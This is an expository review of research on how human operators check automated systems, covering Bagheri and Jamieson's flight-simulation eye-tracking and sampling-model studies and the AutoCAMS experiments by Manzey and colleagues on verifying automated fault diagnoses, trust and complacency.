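Task analysis also identifies what to check without showing how often checking is worthwhile. Suppose that opening both necessary readings takes 1 unit of time, that acting on a wrong diagnosis does as much harm as losing 50 units, and that the readings always expose a wrong diagnosis. If the aid is right 90 percent of the time, acting without checking does an average of 0.1 × 50 = 5 units of harm, so the operator should check. If the aid is right 99 percent of the time, the average harm is only 0.5 units, which is less than the 1 unit lost by checking. The operator would still need the pump and outflow readings to confirm a diagnosis, but checking every diagnosis would waste more than it saves.

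### What changes when the automation is more reliable

The standards differ most in how they depend on reliability. If an automated system improves from handling 80 percent of faults to handling 95 percent, the share left for the operator falls from 20 percent to 5 percent, so the operator has a quarter as many faults to find.

| Benchmark | What it prescribes | Effect of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
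| Bandwidth | Looks per second at each reading | None |
| Cost | Time between looks | The best interval doubles |
| SEEV | Share of looks for each display | A smaller share for the automated task, if expectancy refers to automation failures |
| Task analysis | Readings to open before accepting a diagnosis | None |

The bandwidth of a tank level depends on how the liquid moves, and normally not on how often the automation fails, unless the failures themselves make the level move. A blocked pipe and a failed pump also look alike on the level gauge, however good the aid's record is. If operators check less as they learn that an aid is reliable, the cost standard may count this as sensible adjustment, while bandwidth and task analysis will count it as a growing shortfall.

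The cost standard is the natural choice for judging whether an operator used their time well. But under the simple formula, the best interval between checks grows without limit as faults become very rare, so an operator watching a perfect system should never check. This is a problem because the formula treats the fault rate as known and fixed, while real operators have to learn it partly by checking, and one who never checks will not find out that the system has got worse. Some checks are therefore worth making even when they are unlikely to find a fault, but the formula doesn't count the value of what operators learn from them.

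A standard that ignores the automation's reliability makes more sense when operators are told to confirm every diagnosis before acting. An operator who then skips a necessary reading has not done the job, even if skipping such readings saves time on average. Without that instruction, a skipped reading still shows that the operator did not fully verify the diagnosis, but whether they should have depends on the time checking takes and the harm a wrong diagnosis could do.

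## What happened when flight-simulation data were compared with an optimum?

The 1993 experiment on constant and variable reliability lacked both a record of where people looked and a standard for how often they should have looked. Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto supplied both in two 2004 papers. In the first, *Considering Subjective Trust and Monitoring Behavior in Assessing Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, they repeated the experiment with an eye tracker and asked participants how much they trusted the automation. In the second, *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, published in the conference volume *Human Error, Safety and Systems Development*, they worked out the best way to divide attention among the tasks and compared it with how the same participants had divided theirs.

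### The experiment with an eye tracker

Twenty-four people who had never used the simulation trained for ten minutes and then completed four 30-minute sessions, each made up of three ten-minute blocks. The three tasks and the two levels of reliability were the same as in 1993. Each block contained 16 engine-gauge malfunctions. At 87.5 percent reliability, the automated routine corrected 14 and left two for the participant. At 56.25 percent, it corrected nine and left seven. Participants had ten seconds to notice each uncorrected malfunction before the gauge reset itself, and nobody told them about the ones they missed.

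Six people worked with the automation at its higher reliability throughout ("constant high") and six at its lower ("constant low"). For the other twelve, the reliability switched between the two levels every block, with six starting high and six starting low.

The constant-high group caught a smaller share of the failures than any other group. The rarity of failures can't fully explain this, because the variable groups caught significantly more even in the blocks when their automation was also 87.5 percent reliable. But the constant-low group did about as well as the variable groups, whereas the constant-low group in the 1993 experiment did about as badly as the constant-high group. Bagheri and Jamieson suspected that their procedure differed from the original, since they could not find every detail of it. The only finding common to both experiments is therefore that people miss more failures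 when reliability is both constant and high.

The constant-high group also went longest between looks at the gauges. Across all the groups, longer gaps went with fewer detections (a correlation of −0.57). Parasuraman and colleagues had informally watched video of their participants' eyes and seen no systematic difference in scanning, so this was new evidence that people who missed failures looked at the gauges less often.

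Trust did not explain the difference as clearly. Participants rated their trust in the automation on a ten-point scale after each session, and the ratings did not differ significantly between groups or change significantly over time. Bagheri and Jamieson suggested from this that the constant-high group's poor monitoring might not reflect excessive trust. The evidence is weak because the test's statistical power was only 0.3 by their estimate, so it would miss a real difference of the assumed size about seven times in ten. Higher trust did correlate with longer gaps between looks (0.34) and fewer detections (−0.39), but missing failures could itself lead people to trust the automation more.

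The constant-high group also had the least confidence in their own ability to catch failures, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Bagheri and Jamieson suggested that these participants knew the automation was imperfect, saw few failures, and suspected they were missing some. Such self-doubt is hard to reconcile with the older idea of complacency as self-satisfaction.

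### Putting a cost on each way of dividing attention

The model starts from a limited budget of looks. Let *x*, *y* and *z* be the number of looks per second at the gauges, the tracking display and the fuel display. A person can look at only one display at a time, and Bagheri and Jamieson assumed that each look takes a second, so

*x* + *y* + *z* ≤ 1.

The one-second figure is an allowance for beginners. Earlier work by Moray had put the minimum for experienced operators at half a second.

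Each display then has a cost between 0 and 1, which depends only on how often the person looks at it:

- *M*(*x*) is the share of automation failures that the person misses.
- *K*(*y*) is the share of time that the aircraft spends outside its target area.
- *F*(*z*) is the share of time that the fuel level is outside its limits.

The total cost is *M*(*x*) + *K*(*y*) + *F*(*z*). The experimenters told participants that the three tasks were equally important, so for each task the cost is 1 if the operator never looks at the display and 0 if the operator looks every second. As looks become more frequent, the cost falls along an S-shaped curve. The curve is nearly flat at both ends, because very rare looks barely help and somebody who already looks often gains little from looking more.

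To find the actual curves, Bagheri and Jamieson ran a pilot study in which people looked at one display in time with a metronome. For each task, they measured performance at three rates and fitted a curve to the averages. For the gauges, they averaged over the possible starting times. Five people did the tracking task for five minutes at each rate, and three people did the fuel task for four ten-minute blocks at each rate. The fuel results varied widely because success depended heavily on each person's strategy for using the pumps.

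The last step is to find the cheapest combination. Extra looks never raise the cost, so the best plan uses the whole budget and *x* + *y* + *z* = 1. Bagheri and Jamieson solved the problem separately for each level of reliability:

| Display | Looks per second, 87.5% reliable | Looks per second, 56.25% reliable | Approximate time between looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine gauges | 0.232 | 0.228 | 4.3 seconds |
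| Tracking | 0.651 | 0.654 | 1.5 seconds |
| Fuel | 0.117 | 0.118 | 8.5 seconds |

The two solutions are almost identical. Participants could not fully achieve either, because they sometimes had to look away from the screen to use the keyboard. Bagheri and Jamieson therefore treated the optimum as a reference point for comparing strategies.

### How the participants compared

Bagheri and Jamieson scored each participant by putting their measured looking rates into the cost curves. The score is an estimate of how much someone would lose by looking at perfectly regular intervals at the same average rate. It does not include the failures that the participant actually missed.

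By this measure, the constant-high group's strategy had a higher cost than any other group's. The difference came from the gauges, because the groups did not differ significantly in the cost of their tracking or fuel monitoring. On the gauges alone, the constant-high group's cost was significantly above the optimum, while the variable groups' cost was not. The variable groups' result also suggests that participants could meet the standard for the gauges despite the keyboard problem.

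Total cost was significantly above the optimum in all four groups except the variable group that started low. People in every group tended to look at the tracking display too little and the fuel display too much. They steered manually, so trust in automation doesn't explain why they looked at the tracking display too little. The tracking optimum might also be wrong for these participants, since it came from only five people in the pilot study.

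These comparisons are probably less certain than the statistical tests suggest. The test of the constant-high group against the optimum has 45 degrees of freedom, which implies 46 separate measurements, but the group had only six members. Measurements from the same person's ten-minute blocks tend to be similar, so 46 of them provide less information than 46 independent observations.

### Why reliability drops out of the optimum

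The optimal strategy is the same at both levels of reliability largely because the model measures missed failures, *M*(*x*), as a percentage of the failures that occur. Each failure comes without warning and lasts up to ten seconds, so an operator who looks at a given rate should catch about the same percentage whether a block contains two failures or seven.

Under this definition, each missed failure adds more to the cost when failures are rarer. It adds 1/2 in a high-reliability block but only 1/7 in a low-reliability block.

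Whether the benefit depends on the percentage of failures caught or the number caught can change which strategy is best. Suppose that extra looks at the gauges would catch another 10 percent of failures but keep the aircraft outside its target area for another 5 percent of the time. Under the model, they are worth making at either level of reliability, because the benefit is 0.10 and the penalty is 0.05. If instead each failure caught is worth a fixed 0.1, the extra looks are worth making only with the less reliable automation. It fails seven times per block, so they catch 0.7 more failures, which is worth 0.07. The more reliable automation fails twice per block, so they catch only 0.2 more, which is worth 0.02.

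Bagheri and Jamieson had a reasonable basis for using percentages. Participants were told that the tasks were equally important, but not what a failure was worth. If the instruction meant "do equally well at all three tasks", the percentage of failures caught is a natural measure. But participants could also have understood the task as keeping the engines healthy. In that case all 16 malfunctions count, including those that the automation corrects, and someone who ignored the gauges would leave 12.5 percent of malfunctions uncorrected with the better automation and about 44 percent with the worse. This second view seems more appropriate for a real aircraft, where a missed failure does the same damage however rare such failures are.

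The choice of definition may not matter much in this simulation. Bagheri and Jamieson noted that the limit of one look per second was not very restrictive, and that someone following the optimal plan could do almost perfectly on all three tasks. If the plan's total penalty is already close to zero, no other plan could do much better, even if rare failures were given less weight. With that lower weight, though, people who look at the gauges less often may also lose little.

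Other evidence of undersampling does not depend on how serious a failure would be. The constant-high group looked at the gauges less than the others but did not do significantly better at steering or fuel management. If looking less had been a sensible tradeoff, we would expect some benefit elsewhere. With six people per group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but the lack of a measured one still seems the best reason to think that the constant-high group checked too little.

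Looking less often might also save effort, which the task scores would not show. Bagheri and Jamieson wrote that somebody watching highly reliable automation spends more of their looks "looking for nothing". The only harm their model counts from those looks is that the person might miss events on other displays. If the looks are also tiring or dull, a person might reasonably make fewer of them. Bagheri and Jamieson suggested that less reliable automation might produce better monitoring, citing an older proposal by Jerison and Wing that detecting a signal rewards people for looking and so keeps them looking. They also questioned whether the gauges needed automating, since a person who looked at them at the optimal rate could catch nearly all the malfunctions without automation.

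### Can someone whose checking improves be complacent?

The constant-high group looked at the gauges less and less often during the first three blocks, then began looking more often in the fourth. By the eighth block the group was monitoring about as efficiently as the others and moving towards the optimum. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that this pattern "argues against the presence of complacency", because other researchers had proposed that complacency develops during long experience with highly reliable automation.

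The conclusion follows only if complacency must increase over time. Moray and Inagaki's definition compares checking with the optimum and does not require a trend. An operator who makes half the optimal number of checks in the first hour and 90 percent of them in the second has checked too little in both hours, despite improving. Bagheri and Jamieson accepted that the group's monitoring "could be interpreted as evidence of complacent behavior" but rejected that interpretation because of the trend.

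The first half hour also largely fits the complacency hypothesis, since people checked less as they gained experience of reliable automation. Checking later recovered, which is evidence against an indefinite decline. But the recovery began at the start of the second session, just after participants had rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in performing each task, and those questions may have reminded them to watch the gauges. Practice may also explain the recovery, because beginners have more attention to spare as they get better at steering. Costs tended to fall over time in all four groups, although this trend was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.09).

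The constant-high group may not have followed a different course from the others. The interaction between reliability and block, which tests for this, was not significant for the time between looks. Much of the eye-tracking data also seems to be missing. 24 people in 12 blocks should provide 288 measurements, but the correlation between looking and detection used only 189. With six people in the constant-high group and gaps in their records, a few individuals could have strongly affected the shape of the curve.

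The constant-high group's detection rate stayed significantly below the other groups' even as its looking rate caught up. Bagheri and Jamieson reasonably took this as a reason to measure attention directly, but it also casts doubt on the claim that the group's monitoring had become efficient. The model assumes that people look at regular intervals, which Bagheri and Jamieson listed as a limitation. Someone who looks at the gauges 12 times a minute at regular intervals has a chance to see every ten-second failure. Someone who bunches the same 12 looks together and leaves one 30-second gap will miss any failure that begins in the first 20 seconds of the gap, because it will end before the next look. The second person would miss about a third of all failures, but the model would give both people the same score. The constant-high group may have bunched its looks this way, or it may have looked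 at failing gauges without noticing anything wrong.

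## How do the process-control experiments score checking, and how far short did operators fall?

Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology studied checking with AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Its readings stay hidden until the operator clicks on them, so the log of mouse clicks shows which readings each person opened and when. The Berlin group worked out which readings people should open before acting on an automated diagnosis, whereas Bagheri and Jamieson had worked out how often people should look at each display.

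### The operator's job in AutoCAMS

AutoCAMS was developed from a simulation that Hockey, Wastell and Sauer built to study how stress affects complex work. Five subsystems control the cabin's oxygen, nitrogen (and with it the pressure), carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. They automatically keep each of these within its target range until something breaks. In the 2012 version, nine malfunctions could occur, all in the oxygen or nitrogen subsystem. For example, a valve could leak, block or stick open, or a sensor could fail.

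When a fault occurs, a master alarm turns red and a clock starts. At the same time, the aid, AFIRA (Automated Fault Identification and Recovery Agent), displays a diagnosis. The operator can accept the diagnosis immediately or check it first. Clicking on a tank, a flow meter or a history graph (a plot of recent values) shows its contents for ten seconds, after which the operator has to click again to see them.

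A repair takes 60 seconds, and with most versions of the aid the operator must meanwhile control the faulty subsystem by hand. If the diagnosis was right, the alarm then turns green and automatic control resumes. If it was wrong, the alarm stays red, and manual control continues until the operator orders the correct repair and it finishes.

Operators also have two side tasks: recording the carbon dioxide level every 60 seconds, and clicking on an icon that appears at random once or twice a minute, supposedly to confirm the radio link with the spacecraft. Checking a diagnosis therefore takes time from these tasks. In the 2012 experiment, people with an aid took an average of 21 to 28 seconds to get from the alarm to the correct repair order. At that speed, a carbon dioxide entry would come due before they finished in roughly two faults out of five.

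### Training and instructions

The participants were engineering students, who needed long training before they could check anything. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) used two four-hour sessions on different days. In the first, students learned to identify and manage faults by hand. In the second, they practised with the aid, then worked with it for 100 minutes while the experimenters recorded their checking.

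*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reported two experiments. The first had two sessions of four and a half hours, and every participant passed a written test of the fault procedures. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) had already described the second, which added a separate day with a 45-minute practical test that people had to pass to take part.

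In all of these experiments, participants were told that the aid could fail and that they should check it. In 2012, they were told that its reliability was high but not perfect, and that they should check each proposed diagnosis before ordering a repair. These instructions make it fairer to compare their checking with a complete list of readings, even though the aid was nearly always right.

The instruction probably also increased checking, because the students had spent the previous few days learning to diagnose every fault themselves and had just heard a warning about the aid. An operator who last heard such a warning years ago may well check less.

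### From a list of readings to a score

To set the benchmark, the Berlin group used a task analysis of each fault to list the readings that would test the aid's diagnosis. They called this a normative model of information sampling and presented it as applying Moray and Inagaki's idea of the eutactic operator, who checks exactly as much as is optimal. The verification score is the percentage of the listed readings that the operator opened between the alarm and the first repair order. In the 2008 experiment, counting began when the operator acknowledged the alarm.

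The score has two versions, one based on the full list of relevant parameters and the other on the shorter list of necessary ones.

The choice of list can reverse the ranking of two operators. Suppose the aid reports a leaking oxygen valve, and that six readings are relevant to this diagnosis, three of them necessary:

| What the operator opens | Score on relevant readings | Score on necessary readings |
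|---|---|---|
| The three necessary readings | 50% | 100% |
| The three other readings | 50% | 0% |
| Two necessary readings and the three others | 83% | 67% |

The operator in the top row confirmed the diagnosis with three clicks. The operator in the bottom row made five clicks and scored much better on relevant readings, but still couldn't rule out some other fault.

Neither version can identify a skeptical operator, who checks more than is optimal. Someone who opens every reading three times gets the same 100 percent as someone who opens each once. Because nobody can score above 100 percent, one person's extra checking can't offset another's lapse, and the average reaches 100 percent only if every participant opens every listed reading for every diagnosis. In the first 2012 experiment, where 42 people checked 18 diagnoses each, a single unopened reading would have brought the average below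 that. An average slightly under 100 percent is therefore weak evidence that operators generally check too little, so the size of the shortfall matters much more than its existence.

The score also covers only what operators do after an alarm. To measure whether people kept watch while the aid was reporting nothing wrong, Bahner and colleagues counted clicks on the readings in the last two minutes before each fault. People averaged 14.4 clicks a minute if the aid had worked perfectly during their training, and 19.1 if it had failed to announce some faults. Bahner and colleagues treated fewer clicks as a sign of greater complacency, but the task analysis doesn't show how many clicks would have been enough. The comparison therefore shows that one group watched more closely than the other, but not whether either group checked too rarely.

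### How much of the list operators opened

The first published experiment to use the verification score also appeared in 2008 and had 24 participants. No group met the benchmark, including one that had seen the aid make wrong diagnoses during training.

Bahner and colleagues also recruited 24 students, but excluded one who did not follow the prescribed procedure for detecting faults. Their aid gave a diagnosis and a list of actions, which the operator carried out by hand. The researchers scored checking on the first nine faults, all of which the aid diagnosed correctly. On average, the students opened 60 percent of the relevant readings.

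This seems a large shortfall for people who had just been told to cross-check, but the score doesn't show how serious it was. In the invented case of the leaking valve, an operator who opened four of the six relevant readings would score 67 percent. Those four could include all three readings needed to verify the diagnosis fully, or only one of them.

Manzey and colleagues calculated both versions of the score in their first 2012 experiment. They divided 56 students into four groups of 14, one of which worked without an aid throughout. The other three groups had aids with different degrees of automation, meaning that the aids took over more or less of the work:

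- One aid gave only a diagnosis.
- Another also listed the actions needed, which the operator had to carry out.
- The most automated aid gave the diagnosis and the list, then carried out every action itself once the operator confirmed.

The experiment had five 40-minute blocks. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks, and the three groups with aids used them in the middle three. Each block contained six faults, which the experimenters matched for type and complexity so that the blocks were equally difficult. In the middle blocks, the aids correctly diagnosed all 18 of these faults but misdiagnosed an extra one at the end of the fourth block.

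Participants completed 93.5 percent of the necessary checks over the 18 correct diagnoses. This percentage did not differ significantly between the three groups or from block to block, although participants opened fewer of the other relevant readings as time went on. Manzey and colleagues described the level as high, "albeit not perfect".

It is hard to tell how much of the missing 6.5 percent was due to the aid. People diagnosing faults by hand may also skip necessary readings, because they forget a step or think they already know the answer. Manzey and colleagues scored verification only in the groups with aids, so there is no comparable figure for manual work. The group without an aid got 87 percent of its diagnoses right in the first block and averaged 91 percent over the next three, while the groups with aids rose to nearly 100 percent. Incomplete checking may have caused some of the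 manual group's errors.

### Harder checks

Faults differed in ways the average does not show. Operators could verify the simplest diagnoses by opening two readings, and moderately complex ones by opening three or four. The most complex faults required two readings and two interventions, because the readings alone left two possible diagnoses.

An intervention means changing something in the system and watching what happens. Suppose an oxygen flow meter reads zero because either the valve is blocked or the meter is broken. The operator could order more oxygen into the cabin and see whether the level rises. This takes more time and thought than a mouse click.

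Participants completed fewer of the necessary steps as the checks became more laborious:

| Complexity of the fault | Steps needed to verify the diagnosis | Steps completed | Diagnoses with a step missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 readings | 97.6% | 2–5% |
| Medium | 3 or 4 readings | 93.1% | 7–28% |
| High | 2 readings and 2 interventions | 91.1% | 9–36% |

The last column is calculated from the other figures, not measured. Its lower values assume that people who skipped any step skipped all of them, and its higher values assume that they skipped one step at a time. For the most complex faults, 8.9 percent of the steps were missing, an average of 0.36 per four-step diagnosis. This means that 36 percent of these diagnoses were not fully verified if people always skipped a single step, or about 18 percent if they usually skipped both interventions.

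These percentages are more worrying than the scores. An operator who completes three of the four steps scores 75 percent, but has not confirmed the diagnosis if the missing step was the one that separates the two possible faults. Operators can score 91 percent and still leave a third of the most complex diagnoses unconfirmed.

Effort plausibly explains the pattern, as Manzey and colleagues had predicted, but the faults also differed in how much skill the checks required. The score gave credit for an intervention only if the operator performed it correctly, so a participant who tried and got it wrong would lose marks just like one who didn't try. Everyone passed the written test on the procedures, but knowing the procedures doesn't guarantee being able to carry them out with an alarm on and a carbon dioxide entry due.

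### A more automated aid

The group with the most automated aid accounted for many of the skipped steps. It checked as fully as the other two groups for faults of low or medium complexity, but completed significantly fewer steps for the most complex ones. Most of its members opened the necessary readings but left out the interventions.

Manzey and colleagues connected this with the fact that the group's members never had to operate the controls after accepting a diagnosis, because the aid did that for them. They seem to have carried the same habit over into checking. Loss of practice could produce the same result, since people may avoid intervening because they are unsure how to do it rather than because they trust the diagnosis. When all the groups returned to manual work in the last block, the two groups with less automated aids kept the oxygen level in range considerably better than they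 had in the first block, while the group with the most automated aid did slightly worse.

This group also acted faster, taking an average of 20.9 seconds from the alarm to the correct repair order, compared with a little over 28 seconds in each of the other groups with aids. Manzey and colleagues concluded that its members accepted the aid's suggestion more quickly. The controls could explain some of the difference, since these participants only had to confirm the aid's plan, whereas the others had to choose the right repair from a menu. When aids differ in this way, verification time is therefore a poorer measure of checking than the list of readings participants opened.

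The group with the most automated aid did better at its other work, unlike the people who looked at the gauges least in Bagheri and Jamieson's flight simulation. Its carbon dioxide entries became more punctual as soon as it got the aid, while the other groups with aids improved more slowly. Its oxygen level was out of range for 103 seconds, compared with about 140 seconds for the other two. Most of this benefit probably came from the aid taking over the manual control, but the experiment can't separate that from any benefit of skipping the interventions.

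By contrast, in an earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues that used essentially the same task, participants with the most highly automated aid spent more time cross-checking its diagnoses than those with a less automated one. Manzey and colleagues warned that strong practice effects and differences in time pressure made this result hard to interpret.

But the aid in the earlier experiment acted on its own unless the operator vetoed it within a fixed period, so operators couldn't speed up the repair by agreeing quickly. In the 2012 experiment, the most automated aid waited for confirmation, so every second spent checking delayed the repair. If that difference explains the conflict, the reward for a quick "yes" may discourage checking more than the degree of automation does. A designer could test this by having the same aid wait for a fixed period in one condition and act immediately on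 confirmation in another.

### Checking after a night without sleep

Another AutoCAMS experiment tested whether tired operators leave more to the aid. Of the 32 engineering students who took part, half used an aid that gave only a diagnosis and half used the most automated aid. Each student worked one session from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and another from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. The sessions were a week apart, and half the students did the night session first.

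The students checked more at night. They opened 97 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 percent during the day, and spent 22.7 seconds on each diagnosis instead of 19.6. Neither result depended significantly on which aid they had. The extra three seconds may only mean that the students were tired and worked more slowly, but slowness would not make them open more readings.

The experimenters suggested that the students knew they were impaired and took more care to avoid mistakes. They also suggested that the students may have been checking to stay awake, in which case the effect might be limited to quiet jobs where operators struggle to stay alert. The difference in readings opened was only just statistically significant, so its size is uncertain.

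The students took more care at night, but they rated that session as more effortful, and their responses to the connection icon slowed as the night went on, even with the aid's help. When tired, they came closer to the benchmark, which was a fixed list of necessary readings. They might have scored less well at night on a benchmark that also counted the effect on other tasks.

Hockey and colleagues had earlier found that people who had lost a night's sleep sampled less information while monitoring a similar system. The two findings are compatible if tired operators watch less closely when all seems well, then check more carefully once an alarm alerts them to a problem. The verification score would reflect only the second change because it excludes everything before the alarm, so an operator who stopped paying attention between alarms but checked every diagnosis perfectly would still score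 100 percent.

### Why the levels are hard to compare

The second 2012 experiment used only the most automated aid. Manzey and colleagues compared the checking of 44 of its 88 participants, who worked through four 30-minute blocks with 20 correct diagnoses. Those whose aid had not failed opened 92.0 percent of the necessary readings, while those who had seen it fail at the start of the session opened 97.4 percent. The measured levels in these experiments are therefore as follows:

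| Experiment | Aid | List used for the score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | Diagnosis and list of actions | Relevant | 60% |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | All three types | Necessary | 93.5% |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | Most automated | Necessary | 92.0% without an early failure, 97.4% with one |
| Sleep-loss experiment | Diagnosis only, or most automated | Necessary | 92% by day, 97% at night |

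The 60 percent is a share of a longer list of readings than the other figures use, so it doesn't show that operators became much more careful between 2008 and 2012. An operator who opened only the necessary readings could score about 60 percent and still confirm every diagnosis, while another could open 60 percent of the relevant readings and miss several necessary ones. Converting one score into the other requires knowing which readings each person opened.

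Training may also have contributed to the gap. Bahner and colleagues describe manual practice followed by practice with the aid, whereas the later experiments tested participants before letting them continue. The second 2012 experiment explicitly admitted only those who had passed a practical test. People who know which readings settle a diagnosis can check it with fewer clicks and are less likely to miss a reading they need.

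The mix of faults also affects the average. In the first 2012 experiment, the same people scored 97.6 percent on the simplest faults and 91.1 percent on the most complex. That gap is wider than any between the three averages for rested operators who had not yet seen their aid fail, which were 92.0, 92 and 93.5 percent. An experiment that included a few more of the complex faults could therefore produce a lower checking score even if its participants were just as careful.

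## Does checking decline as operators gain experience of reliable automation?

The average scores in the AutoCAMS experiments cover whole sessions, so they don't show whether people checked less as a session went on. The usual account of complacency predicts that they would. An operator who has checked twenty diagnoses and found them all correct might well see less reason to check the next one.

Reichenbach and colleagues describe the expected process as two feedback loops. In the positive loop, correct advice raises the operator's trust, and the operator puts less effort into checking. Because the aid is usually right, nothing bad follows, and the saved effort reinforces the habit, so the operator checks even less. They compare this with "learned carelessness", a concept that Luedtke and Moebus had built into a cognitive model. In the negative loop, a failure lowers trust and the operator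 goes back to checking. Reichenbach and colleagues expected this loop to be much stronger than the positive one, partly because Lee and Moray had found in 1992 that a single failure could considerably reduce people's trust in a system.

If the positive loop works as described, a run of correct diagnoses should raise trust and reduce checking, and a longer run should leave more operators ready to accept a wrong diagnosis. AutoCAMS seems a good place to test this because, as long as the aid is right, an operator who skips a reading loses nothing and has more time for the side tasks.

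### Which readings people stopped opening

The clearest sign of a decline is in the first 2012 experiment, in which three groups worked with an aid for three 40-minute blocks. The share of relevant readings they opened fell significantly from block to block (*F*(2, 78) = 9.43, *p* < 0.01). This *F* value implies that a change common to the whole sample accounted for about a fifth of the variation in people's scores between blocks. Manzey and colleagues do not give an average for each block, so the size of the fall in percentage points is unknown. They note that people also checked less over time in the earlier experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), the first to use the verification score.

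But the share of necessary readings that operators opened stayed level, so nearly all the decline must have come from readings that were useful but not necessary. In the invented case of the leaking oxygen valve, an operator who went from opening all six relevant readings to opening only the three necessary ones would still confirm every diagnosis.

Manzey and colleagues call this an optimisation of sampling, in which people learned which readings they needed to settle a diagnosis and stopped opening the rest. That explains the pattern better than growing trust does, because someone who was losing interest in checking would have no reason to keep opening the readings that matter most. The time people took before ordering a repair also did not fall significantly over the three blocks.

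Still, a real decline might begin in the same way. People who are gradually giving up on checking could drop the least useful readings first and the important ones later, and two hours with the aid may not have been long enough for them to start dropping the important ones. If people who diagnosed faults by hand also narrowed their search as they gained practice, then practice could explain the change without the aid's good record. But the manual group's checking was not scored.

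Bahner and colleagues found no significant decline in checking across the first nine faults, which they divided into three successive sets of three. The share of relevant readings that people opened after an alarm did not change significantly, and neither did their clicks in the quiet periods before faults. The share of readings opened is the same kind of score that fell in the 2012 experiment, and its average of 60 percent was high enough for a decline to show.

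With only 23 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest decline. The measurements may also have started too late. Before the scored session, the students had used the aid for three 20-minute training units containing ten faults, and the aid had handled all ten correctly for half of them. If checking drops quickly at first and then levels off, much of the drop could have happened during training.

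The flight-simulation data don't settle the matter, because the constant-high group's early decline in looking gave way to a recovery.

### Does a longer run of correct diagnoses make people careless?

The second 2012 experiment tested the two feedback loops directly by varying how many correct diagnoses people saw and whether they had seen the aid fail. Its 2010 and 2012 write-ups count as one piece of evidence.

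The 88 engineering students all used the most automated aid, in four groups of 22. Two groups received five correct diagnoses in a single 30-minute block before the aid gave a wrong one. The other two received 20 correct diagnoses over four such blocks before the wrong one. In each pair, one group had also received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The experimenters told everybody to expect five blocks, so that nobody could guess when the session would end.

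Students rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale before each block and at the end. The experimenters hid this question among 17 others about trust in parts of the system and their reliability, so that students would be less likely to guess which question mattered. They tracked trust and checking over time only in the two groups that worked for four blocks.

Trust developed much as the theory predicts. Among students who had not seen a failure, it was already high after training and rose further over the first three blocks. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, trust fell to slightly below where it had started. The published tests cover both the rise and this sharp fall, so the evidence for the rise alone is weaker than the overall significance level (*p* < 0.01) suggests.

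Although the students' trust rose, the share of necessary readings they opened did not change significantly over the four blocks (*F*(3, 126) = 1.11; significance would require about 2.7). There was also no sign that checking diverged between students who had seen an early failure and those who had not. Trust may have to rise further, or stay high for longer than it did in these two hours, before it affects what people do.

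The errors at the end of the session give a second test. If reliable experience breeds carelessness, then students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses should have accepted the final wrong one more often than students who had seen five:

| Wrong diagnosis at the start? | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No | 6 of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis (27.3%) | 3 of 22 (13.6%) |
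| Yes | 0 of 22 (0%) | 2 of 22 (9.1%) |

Among students without an early failure, those given the longer run made half as many errors. The difference could easily be chance. An exact test on the counts in the top row gives *p* = 0.46, so a gap at least this large would turn up nearly half the time if the length of the run made no difference. The result doesn't show that more reliable experience protects people, but it does count against a strong version of the carelessness account, which predicts more errors after the longer run.

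Practice may have hidden some of the effect. A student who has worked through 20 faults has had more practice at checking diagnoses than one who has worked through five, and should be quicker to spot a reading that doesn't fit. If experience also makes people more careless, the two changes could roughly cancel. To separate them, a study would need to compare people with equal practice but different experience of the aid, for example by having one group diagnose faults by hand for the first three blocks.

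These results also seem to conflict with Molloy and Parasuraman's 1996 experiment, in which people were more likely to miss a single automation failure when it came late in the session. This may be because those participants had to notice the failure without any alert, while in AutoCAMS a red alarm and a displayed diagnosis prompted the student to check each time. It is probably easier to keep up a routine that starts with an alarm than to keep looking at gauges when nothing seems to be happening. However, the clicks that Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey counted in quiet periods are closer to the 1996 task, and those did not decline either.

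### One failure against twenty successes

In the experiment, a single failure had a clearer effect on checking than repeated successes did. Students took 97.4 percent of the necessary readings after an early failure and 92.0 percent without one, so those without one skipped about three times as many. If every diagnosis had needed three readings, a student would have skipped one or two of the 60 after an early failure and about five without one.

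Students who had seen an early failure also made fewer errors. Two of these 44 students (4.5 percent) accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen one (about 20 percent). Manzey and colleagues report this difference as significant at *p* < 0.03. An exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives *p* = 0.049. This is fairly good evidence that an early failure helps, but it gives little information about the size of the benefit.

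Trust recovered slowly after the early failure. It was still clearly lower after five correct diagnoses, and it rose over the next ten but never reached the other group's level. The experimenters estimated that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one wrong one.

This need not mean that people overreact to failures, because a failure is much more informative than a success when people expect an aid to be reliable. Suppose an operator starts out expecting one wrong diagnosis in 20, and treats that expectation as if it came from 20 diagnoses already seen. A correct diagnosis then lowers the estimated error rate only from 5 percent to 4.8 percent (one in 21), while a wrong one raises it to 9.5 percent (two in 21). After the wrong diagnosis, the operator needs 19 correct ones in a row to return to 5 percent (two in 40). An operator who started from one in 100 would need 99 to return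 to 1 percent.

That reasoning fits the trust ratings but not the students' checking. If checking had followed the estimated error rate, it would have declined as trust recovered, but it stayed nearly complete to the end of the session. Reichenbach and colleagues conclude that a failure has a more lasting effect on behaviour than on trust.

There are at least two possible reasons for this. The students had already heard the experimenters' warning, but seeing the aid fail may have made a stronger impression, and a memorable event can keep a habit going after the feeling behind it has faded. Or the failure may have worked partly as training, because students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had to control the faulty subsystem by hand until they found the real fault, which is useful practice in choosing the right readings. The second explanation doesn't involve trust, and it predicts that diagnosing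 an extra fault by hand, without the aid, would improve later checking about as much as the aid's failure did.

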